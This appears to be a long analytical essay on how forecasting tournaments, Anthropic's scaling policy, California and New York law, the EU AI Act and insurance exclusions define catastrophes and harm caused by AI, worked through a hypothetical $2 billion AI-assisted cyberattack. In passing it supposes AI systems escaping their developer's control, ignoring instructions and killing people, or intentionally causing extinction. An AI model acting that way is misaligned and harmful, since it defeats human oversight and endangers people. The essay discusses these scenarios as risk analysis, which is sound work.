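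*Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also covers incidents with 100 deaths. According to clarifications given in reply to readers, AI counts if a human tells it to cause a disaster without giving details, but not if it serves only as a "research assistant". If a year has borderline events and no clear ones, the question is canceled for that year, so forecasters should exclude such years when calculating the probability. For example, if the chance of a clear AI disaster is 10%, the chance of only borderline ones is 30%, and the chance of neither is 60%, they should answer 10/70, or about 14%.

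### Why the tournament's risks do not add up

The tournament also covered catastrophes from other sources. The table gives the superforecasters' median probabilities that each source would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100.

| Source | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% |
| AI | 2.13% |
| Biological | 1.8% |
| Non-anthropogenic, such as an asteroid | 0.05% |
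| Sum of the above | 7.98% |
| Any source, asked separately | 9.05% |

These figures don't imply that AI accounts for 24% of the risk (2.13/9.05), or that sources missing from the list account for the remaining 1.07 points.

The list omits some sources, such as a famine or a long conventional war, and its four categories overlap. A nuclear war that starts with an AI's false alarm belongs under both AI and nuclear weapons, and an epidemic from an AI-designed virus belongs under both AI and biology. If such double counting adds 1.5 points to the sum, the four categories cover only 6.48 points of distinct risk, and the missing sources account for 2.57 points instead of 1.07. Because double counting can offset missing categories, a sum close to the total is no evidence that the list is complete.

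Two unrelated catastrophes could also happen in the same century. If the four risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 7.78%, only 0.2 percentage points below the sum. The difference is much larger when the probabilities are large. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. Those chances add up to more than 180%, so the risks cannot be mutually exclusive. At exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same events.

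Medians need not add up even when the categories do not overlap. In this invented example, every forecaster's own numbers are consistent.

| | AI | Nuclear | Biological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| Third forecaster | 1% | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |

The medians for the three sources sum to 3%, a quarter of the median total. Something similar may explain part of the gap in the tournament's extinction forecasts, where the superforecasters' medians for the four sources sum to 0.47% but their median for extinction from any source was 1%.

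A 2023 follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Participants estimated when, if ever, AI would cause one of several bad outcomes, including extinction and a halving of the population. The sceptics' medians were 7.6% for before 2100, 12% for the next century, 20% for the following eight centuries or so, and 70% for never, which add up to 109.6%.

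Another problem with the tournament's biological figure is that forecasters gave the estimates behind it without team debate, though they had spent months debating AI and nuclear weapons. The institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens publicly could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a single survey afterwards, which most but not all participants answered. The 1.8% is the sum of the two medians, 0.8% and 1%.

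### Catastrophe from any source and catastrophe from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent survey, the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any source, again defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years, and the probability of one directly caused by AI. Researchers could therefore compare the two estimates for each respondent. Respondents gave both estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

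| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any source by 2100 was 15%. The institute calculated each respondent's share before taking the median, which avoids dividing one median by another.

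The shares still depend on what respondents meant by a catastrophe from AI. In written comments, those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave it a low share rejected that premise and saw war and disease as large risks in their own right. This is partly a disagreement about words. Suppose two forecasters both expect a 15% risk of catastrophe, with 3 percentage points from an AI system itself attacking people, 7 from people attacking others with AI's help, and 5 from events in which AI plays no part. If one counts only the first kind as "directly caused by AI" and the other counts the first two, their shares are 20% and 67%, even though they agree on the probability of each kind.

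The ambiguity remains in the institute's summary, which also uses the term "AI-related" for the same catastrophes. That term could cover all ten points and perhaps more, whereas "directly caused" most naturally covers three.

The same survey included a question about smaller disasters, asking for the chance that an "AI-driven" event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A strike like the one in Minab would kill enough people to qualify, but resolvers would have to decide whether AI had driven it, and investigators still dispute whether AI drove the real strike.

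### Alternatives and what they cost

Forecasters can avoid arguments about causes by predicting only the total number of deaths. A catastrophe that killed 10% of today's population would cause more than 800 million deaths, which demographers could detect without computer logs. But the question would resolve the same way whether a supervolcano or a rogue AI system caused the deaths, so a government could not use the forecast to decide how much to spend on either risk.

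Comparing forecasts of the total risk under two AI scenarios measures AI's effect without requiring anyone to label each catastrophe. The comparison also includes AI's benefits and its indirect effects, such as a war that begins because AI has made submarines easy to find. The LEAP results show how much this measure can differ from the share of the risk that respondents attribute to AI. In the slow scenario, a 2% risk from AI and a 30% share imply a total of about 6.7%. If rapid progress raises the total to 15%, it accounts for about 55% of the risk in that scenario, compared with the 67% that respondents attributed to AI. If AI-designed vaccines then prevented natural epidemics and reduced the total from 15% to 13%, AI's share should fall, because AI would have made catastrophe less likely. The share due to rapid progress would fall to just under half, but AI's share by label would rise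 to 77% because fewer other catastrophes would remain.

This method also works for slow decline. The LEAP experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies an established index would class as authoritarian in 2040, which can be counted without deciding whether AI caused any particular country's decline. There are two now, China and Russia. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave about a 25% chance that there would be at least four if AI progress is rapid.

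One drawback is that only one scenario can happen, so at least one of the two forecasts never resolves. If progress falls between the two descriptions, neither forecast resolves. As with the biorisk survey's conditional forecasts, the difference between the forecasts may also reflect differences between the two worlds other than AI progress. Someone must also judge which scenario has occurred, although checking what AI can do in 2030 is much easier than establishing why hundreds of millions of people died.

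A third option is to let a catastrophe have several causes. Forecasters could estimate the risk from AI alone, from nuclear weapons alone and from both together, which would make the double counting visible. Three sources produce only seven combinations, but the 24 kinds of AI risk in the expert survey produce nearly 17 million. Resolvers would also have to apply a causal test to every source, not only to AI. The shares attributed to each source would still add up to more than 100%, as they do for asbestos and smoking.

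Rosenberg and colleagues instead made their categories mutually exclusive, which showed where the two groups disagreed most. The worried group's median for extinction through human misuse of AI by 2100 was 0.5%, about 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%. For extinction that an AI system causes intentionally, the worried group's median was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. But a resolver must put each event in one category, even if it fits two. If a terrorist released an AI agent that then ignored its instructions and killed far more people than intended, the event would be both misuse and loss of control.

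The last option is to let a panel assign shares of responsibility after the event. *Long list of AI questions* includes a simple model for this, a question about computing efficiency that resolves to a "resolution council's" best estimate. If a panel decided that AI was 40% responsible for a catastrophe, the question would resolve to 40% instead of yes or no. A forecaster who expected a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 40% share for AI would answer 4%.

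Unlike a council that estimates efficiency, however, a panel that divides responsibility may not be measuring anything. Several ways of dividing the same deaths fit the facts equally well, as with the interaction between asbestos and smoking. Even the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could not agree on one explanation. Forecasters would partly be predicting the opinions of panelists who haven't been chosen yet. McCaslin and colleagues' questions already have this problem. PV50 depends on what the researcher Chris Olah, or a replacement nominated by a panel of experts, believes in 2050.

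### A question that someone could resolve

The panel's task becomes clearer if its members estimate a counterfactual instead of a share of responsibility. A set of questions could combine this with the total:

1. Will more than 10% of the people alive at the start of any five-year period before 2100 die within it?
2. What would the probability be if AI had stayed at the level available on 1 January 2027, with everything else the same until that date?
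3. If such a catastrophe happens, in how many of 100 similar worlds with AI frozen at that level would it have happened anyway?

Forecasters would answer the first two now. Panel members would answer the third after a catastrophe, and the question would resolve to 100 minus their median answer. If three members said 90, 60 and 20, AI progress since 2027 would be assigned 40%. The question has no one-year limit, so the virus designed in 2040 would count fully if nobody could have made it without newer AI. The panel would also have to consider what people would have used instead of the newer AI, which HS40 leaves open.

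These questions also have drawbacks. The second can never resolve, because nobody will see the world it describes. The third covers only AI progress after 2027, so it would miss a catastrophe caused by today's models. Covering slow decline without mass deaths would require a parallel set of questions about how governments behave. A forecasting website also cannot provide the permanent organisation the panel would need to replace members who die, or the legal power it would need to obtain records from AI companies and armies.

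Precise criteria can also produce answers that look wrong. The LEAP survey had a question about when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. Nobody had to argue about whether this counted. It did not, because Anthropic had already released the models. But many people would call the order the kind of restriction that the question was about.

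Waiting until 2100 to test these forecasts would be too late for the governments that want to use them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and recommends asking a mix of questions. Short-term questions can show who forecasts well, but so far they have not settled whether to believe the superforecasters' 2.13% or the experts' 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

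Short-term questions could also test the resolvers. Two panels could separately apply the third question to the Minab strike, the Hugging Face break-in and a dozen other incidents, using the same records. If one panel attributed 20% of an incident to AI and the other 80%, forecasters would know that the criteria were too vague to use for a catastrophe in 2090. Questions about cybercrime would be easier to resolve, because the FBI publishes reported losses every year. The median LEAP expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The faster progress would therefore account for 34% of the $70 billion, and nobody would have to decide which frauds AI had caused.

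## How laws, company policies and insurance contracts define harm caused by AI

Legislators, AI companies and insurers have already had to choose words to describe AI's role in causing harm, and that wording determines who must report an incident and who must pay for it.

A hypothetical attack shows how much the wording of these definitions matters. A criminal gang breaks into a software supplier with stolen passwords, then uses a leading AI model to write the code that spreads its malware to the supplier's customers. The attack destroys $1.2 billion of equipment and data and costs another $800 million in lost sales. Individuals own $40 million of the destroyed data, companies bear all the other losses, and nobody dies. Without AI, the gang's own code would have reached a quarter as many customers and caused a quarter of the losses, so the model accounts for $1.5 billion of the $2 billion.

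### "Directly caused by an AI model"

The narrowest wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which set out the precautions the company would take before training or releasing more dangerous models. The policy covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. It also had to be on a very large scale, such as a death toll in the thousands or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

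The $2 billion attack is about a hundred times too small. If it were 200 times larger, it would do $400 billion of damage with the model and $100 billion without it. The gang would have attacked anyway, but without the model the damage would not have reached that scale, so the attack would meet the but-for part of the test. It would probably meet the "directly" part too. The policy named misuse, including help with cyberattacks, as a main source of catastrophic risk, so a criminal's involvement can't have been enough to make AI's role indirect. In a footnote, Anthropic said it meant to leave out "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which it considered important but outside the document's scope.

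In another footnote, Anthropic dealt with overdetermination by measuring a model's risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, so that nobody could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. For example, the yearly chance of some disaster might be 0.1% when attackers have only search engines and textbooks, and 0.3% once any leading model will help them. If three companies offer such models, withdrawing one leaves the chance at 0.3%, but a company using this baseline must still treat its own model as adding 0.2 percentage points.

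### What a definition based on one model misses

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the 2023 policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers it from evidence such as test scores and experts' attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. The instrument is valid if its risk levels match the real risk, and reliable if different assessors would assign the same level.

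Three of Kasirzadeh's six criticisms concern Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. The definition refers to a single model, although attackers can combine several models that each look safe, and small harms from many systems can accumulate. The word "directly" excludes long causal chains, such as an arms race over AI that leads to a war. Anthropic also did not justify its figures for deaths and damage. A company that could choose its own threshold would have a reason to set it high, because a higher threshold would put its models in a lower risk class.

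Combinations of models are mainly a problem for testing. The definition may well cover an attack that needs a component from each of three models, but someone who tests each model separately could pass all three, because none can carry out the attack alone. The definition itself fails when no single model is necessary for the attack, for instance when any two of the three would be enough.

In reply to the point about indirect causes, a defender of the policy could say that a company can test whether its model helps people make a weapon, but not whether releasing it will start an arms race. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating long causal chains and interactions between models, but acknowledged that the results might not carry over to the real world. The narrow definition was therefore a reasonable guide to what one company should test, but it would be a poor way to count the catastrophes that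 AI causes.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. This definition contains no causal test, but the thresholds at which a model requires stronger safeguards do use causal words. One threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts whom a team would "otherwise" have to recruit to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date stops the baseline from rising each time someone releases a better model.

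Another threshold in Anthropic's policy is met if AI progress doubles in speed and it is plausible that the automation of research, rather than more staff or computing power, is substantially responsible. To apply this threshold, Anthropic would have to attribute the speedup to its causes.

Version 3.4 also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stated reason is that a careful company that pauses alone might leave the world less safe. This is consistent with the 2023 footnote about competitors, because a model can contribute to a risk even if withdrawing the model would not reduce it.

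### "Materially contribute"

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers smaller disasters and has a weaker causal test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model need only contribute to the incident, and all the damage counts towards the threshold, not only the part the model added. The law does not define "materially", but in *Fairchild*, the English asbestos case, it meant more than trivially.

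The $2 billion attack would probably still fall outside the law, because the model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

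In the example, the model wrote code and the gang directed the attack. If the gang had told an AI agent to attack the supplier's customers and left it unsupervised, the law would probably apply. The case would be harder if a gang member had approved each target after only a glance, since the law does not define "meaningful" either. The developer would then have a reason to argue that the criminals had supervised its model carefully. Human direction makes no difference for weapons, so the law could apply to a gang that used the same model to make a nerve agent, however closely the gang supervised the work.

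The type of loss matters too, because lost sales may not count as damage to property. The $1.2 billion of destroyed equipment and data passes the threshold. But if the gang had destroyed $900 million of property and cost its victims $1.1 billion in sales, the attack might not qualify, even though the total would still be $2 billion.

SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad category that includes chatbots. Code that anyone could copy from a hacking forum would not count, but code available only from another company's chatbot would. California, like Anthropic in 2023, therefore does not let a developer dismiss a risk because a competitor's model poses it too.

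### A criminal between the developer and the harm

New York at first set a stricter test for harm inflicted by someone other than the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, applied to harm that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". But if another person inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means, such as a different design.

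The second condition is the hardest to apply, because whether an attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model depends on whether a court considers one user or all of them. If one user in ten million plans a major cyberattack, any particular user is extremely unlikely to attack, but a company with 100 million users should expect about ten who plan one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described this standard as narrower than California's.

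The clause never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the act on 27 March 2026, which applies from 1 January 2027. The replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026) has no special test for human intermediaries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the new definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's. New York adds, however, that a fall in share value is not damage to property. If the attack had destroyed $800 million of equipment and reduced companies' market value by $1.2 billion, it would not reach the threshold.

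Legislators loosened the causal test while also weakening the law's restrictions and penalties. The 2025 version banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The 2026 version has no such ban. It requires developers to publish and follow their safety plans and to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both versions preserve a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, and neither gives victims a new right to sue.

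### "Directly or indirectly"

The European Union's AI Act appears to go further. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, should decide whether an incident led to harm "directly or indirectly". In one example, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on it, and the patient is harmed by the wrong treatment. This counts as indirect harm even though the doctor chose the treatment. The guidance still applies a but-for test, which requires that the harm "in its concrete form" would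 not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident.

The phrase "in its concrete form" widens the test. Without the AI, the gang in the example would still have attacked, but it would not have done $2 billion of damage to these particular customers. The test is still too strict when evidence is missing. Any of the three chatbots in the earlier case might have supplied the decisive code, but none was more likely than not to be a but-for cause. The Commission also counts incidents that are "likely to be causal", but if "likely" means above 50%, none of the three companies would have to report. Yet authorities would need reports from all three to find out whose model supplied the code.

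The guidance does include a valuable rule about evidence, which requires a provider to inform the authorities before it changes a system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's examples include overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. A similar rule for AI companies' internal systems might have led OpenAI's security staff to pause before the rebuild that accidentally erased the agents' message board.

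These rules do not yet fully apply. According to DLA Piper, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved the start date for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The draft guidance also does not cover general-purpose models such as the one the gang used. If a general-purpose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer has a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

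The $2 billion attack would probably trigger that duty, since it seriously harmed property and "indirectly" can include a criminal's use of the model. A developer might object that there was no incident or malfunction because the model did what a user asked. This argument is weak if the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests. It is stronger if the developer had not, which gives less careful companies a better excuse for not reporting.

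Two recent cases show that the boundary is unclear in practice. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed that break-in to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The same article notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

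### When courts may presume causation

The EU's main new rules on compensation are in the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not careless, but the victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

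Presumptions can help the victim prove two of these, the defect and the causal link. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. It must also presume a defect if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect.

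Another presumption covers complex products. If proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, the victim need only show that the product was likely defective, that the defect likely caused the harm, or both. The directive does not set a percentage for "likely". The change matters most in countries such as Germany, where judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact. It may matter less in Ireland, where civil courts already accept a fact if it is more likely than not.

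A victim who lost her family records in the gang's attack could use these rules against the model's developer. If she showed that the filter meant to block requests for malicious code was defective, and that malware damage is typical of such a failure, the court would presume causation. The developer could rebut this with logs showing that the gang already had working code. If the developer could identify the quarter of victims whom the gang would have reached without AI, it could also argue that she was one of them.

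Under the presumptions, a defect must still have caused the damage, whereas the exception in *Fairchild* can make a company liable merely for increasing a risk. But the manufacturer may lose if the evidence is missing, so a developer has a reason to keep records, as it would under the rule in *Summers*. The directive also does not let a manufacturer reduce what it owes the victim because a third party, such as the gang, helped cause the damage.

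However, only private individuals can claim, and only for injury and certain kinds of damage to property and data. At most $40 million of the $2 billion would qualify. The companies would have to rely on national law or their contracts for the other $1.96 billion.

The proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped them. The Commission published it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims that companies or individuals brought under national law. If a victim proved that a developer was at fault and that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. In the example, a court could have presumed that a carelessly built filter led the model to write the code, but each company would have had to show that the code had reached its network. The Commission announced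 in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

### Insurance that excludes any use of AI

The broadest causal wording is in insurance clauses that exclude cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for certain injuries and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It applies to claims arising from the use of AI by any person or entity, not only the policyholder.

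American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring little more than a but-for connection, so an insurance exclusion with that wording can apply to accidents that AI did not make more likely. If a van driver hits a cyclist on a route chosen by an AI program, the collision would not have happened had the program chosen a different street. An exclusion for any use of AI could, if read literally, exclude the crash from coverage even if the program's routes are no more dangerous than a human dispatcher's.

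The exclusion removes more cover as AI spreads. If a company's accidents cost $1 million a year on average and AI plays some part in 5% of them, a literal reading of the exclusion removes $50,000 of cover. If AI later plays a part in 95%, the same reading removes $950,000, even if the accidents are no more frequent or severe. The company would then have almost no cover for the risks it bought the policy to insure.

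Shareholders of one company damaged in the $2 billion attack might sue its directors for neglecting security. Under an exclusion for AI use by any person, the insurer could refuse to pay because the gang had used AI, even if the directors never had. If the gang would have reached this company without AI, the directors could argue that the claim did not arise from AI. To show this, they would need the same evidence about the gang's own code that other courts and investigators would struggle to obtain.

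Insurers have good reason to worry about AI because one model can cause losses for many customers at once. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has an independent 1% chance of a total loss in a year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely face more than 130. If all 10,000 rely on one model that has a 1% chance each year of causing them all a total loss, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but in about one year out of 100 the insurer would owe $10 billion.

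Excluding every use of AI is a crude answer to this problem because it also removes cover for the van accident, which does not involve the other 9,999 customers. Insurers can instead cap what they will pay for failures of any one model, or sell separate AI cover with its own limits. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

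Policyholders can ask for narrower wording, such as an exclusion that applies only to AI products they sell, or only if an AI failure was the main cause of the loss. They can also dispute a broad reading in court, where the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies and judges resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. In *American States Insurance v. Koloms* (1997), a faulty furnace filled a building with carbon monoxide, and the insurer relied on a pollution exclusion. The Supreme Court of Illinois limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution, partly because a literal reading would have excluded many ordinary accidents. A court could limit an AI exclusion in the same way.

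A policyholder's victory in court may not protect later customers. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, some of which refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike action. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, but by then Lloyd's had told its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks explicitly.

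### Reports and payments

Each text gives a different answer for the same $2 billion attack.

| Text | Causal wording | Result for the attack | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Directly caused, and would not have occurred otherwise | Too small | Testing and safeguards |
| SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | Materially contribute | Probably excluded, because people directed it | Safety plans and reports |
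| EU AI Act | Directly or indirectly leads to | Probably included | A report to the AI Office |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | A defect caused the damage, with presumptions | At most $40 million qualifies | Compensation |
| Broad insurance exclusion | Arising from anyone's use of AI | Probably applies to most claims | Loss of cover |

A broad causal test makes more sense for reports than for payments because an unnecessary report costs less than a wrongful payment. Suppose AI was a but-for cause of 100 out of 1,000 suspicious incidents, and a broad rule picks out 95 of those 100, plus 400 others. If a report costs $50,000 to prepare, the 400 unnecessary reports cost $20 million. If the same rule made developers pay an average of $20 million per incident, they would pay $8 billion for harm they had not caused. A narrow rule that picked out 40 of the 100, plus ten others, would greatly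 reduce the wrongful payments. But if it also governed reporting, investigators would get no reports on 60 of the incidents they most needed to study.

Developers also have to report incidents before anyone knows the cause. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers an incident, and New York allows 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred. The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems range from two to 15 days, and a provider can send an incomplete report first. The investigations of the Minab strike and the Hugging Face break-in took much longer than any of these deadlines allow.

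By this reasoning, California and New York use the wrong restriction for a reporting rule. "Materially contribute" is suitably broad, but the states count a cyberattack only if it had no meaningful human oversight, which would exclude the $2 billion attack and most others in which criminals use AI as a tool. The states could instead require reports of any cyberattack above a certain size in which a model wrote working code, and leave the courts to decide who was responsible.

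Broad definitions cause problems even in reporting rules. The Commission warns that without a filter, authorities would receive information that requires no action. Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. New York reduces this risk by exempting reports from public disclosure and preserving the developer's right to blame others, but the exemption also keeps the details from outside researchers. They will see only the anonymised totals that California plans to publish from 2027 and New York from 2028. These totals could help researchers estimate how often AI contributes to harm if the states also publish what AI did in each kind of incident and what safeguards were in place.
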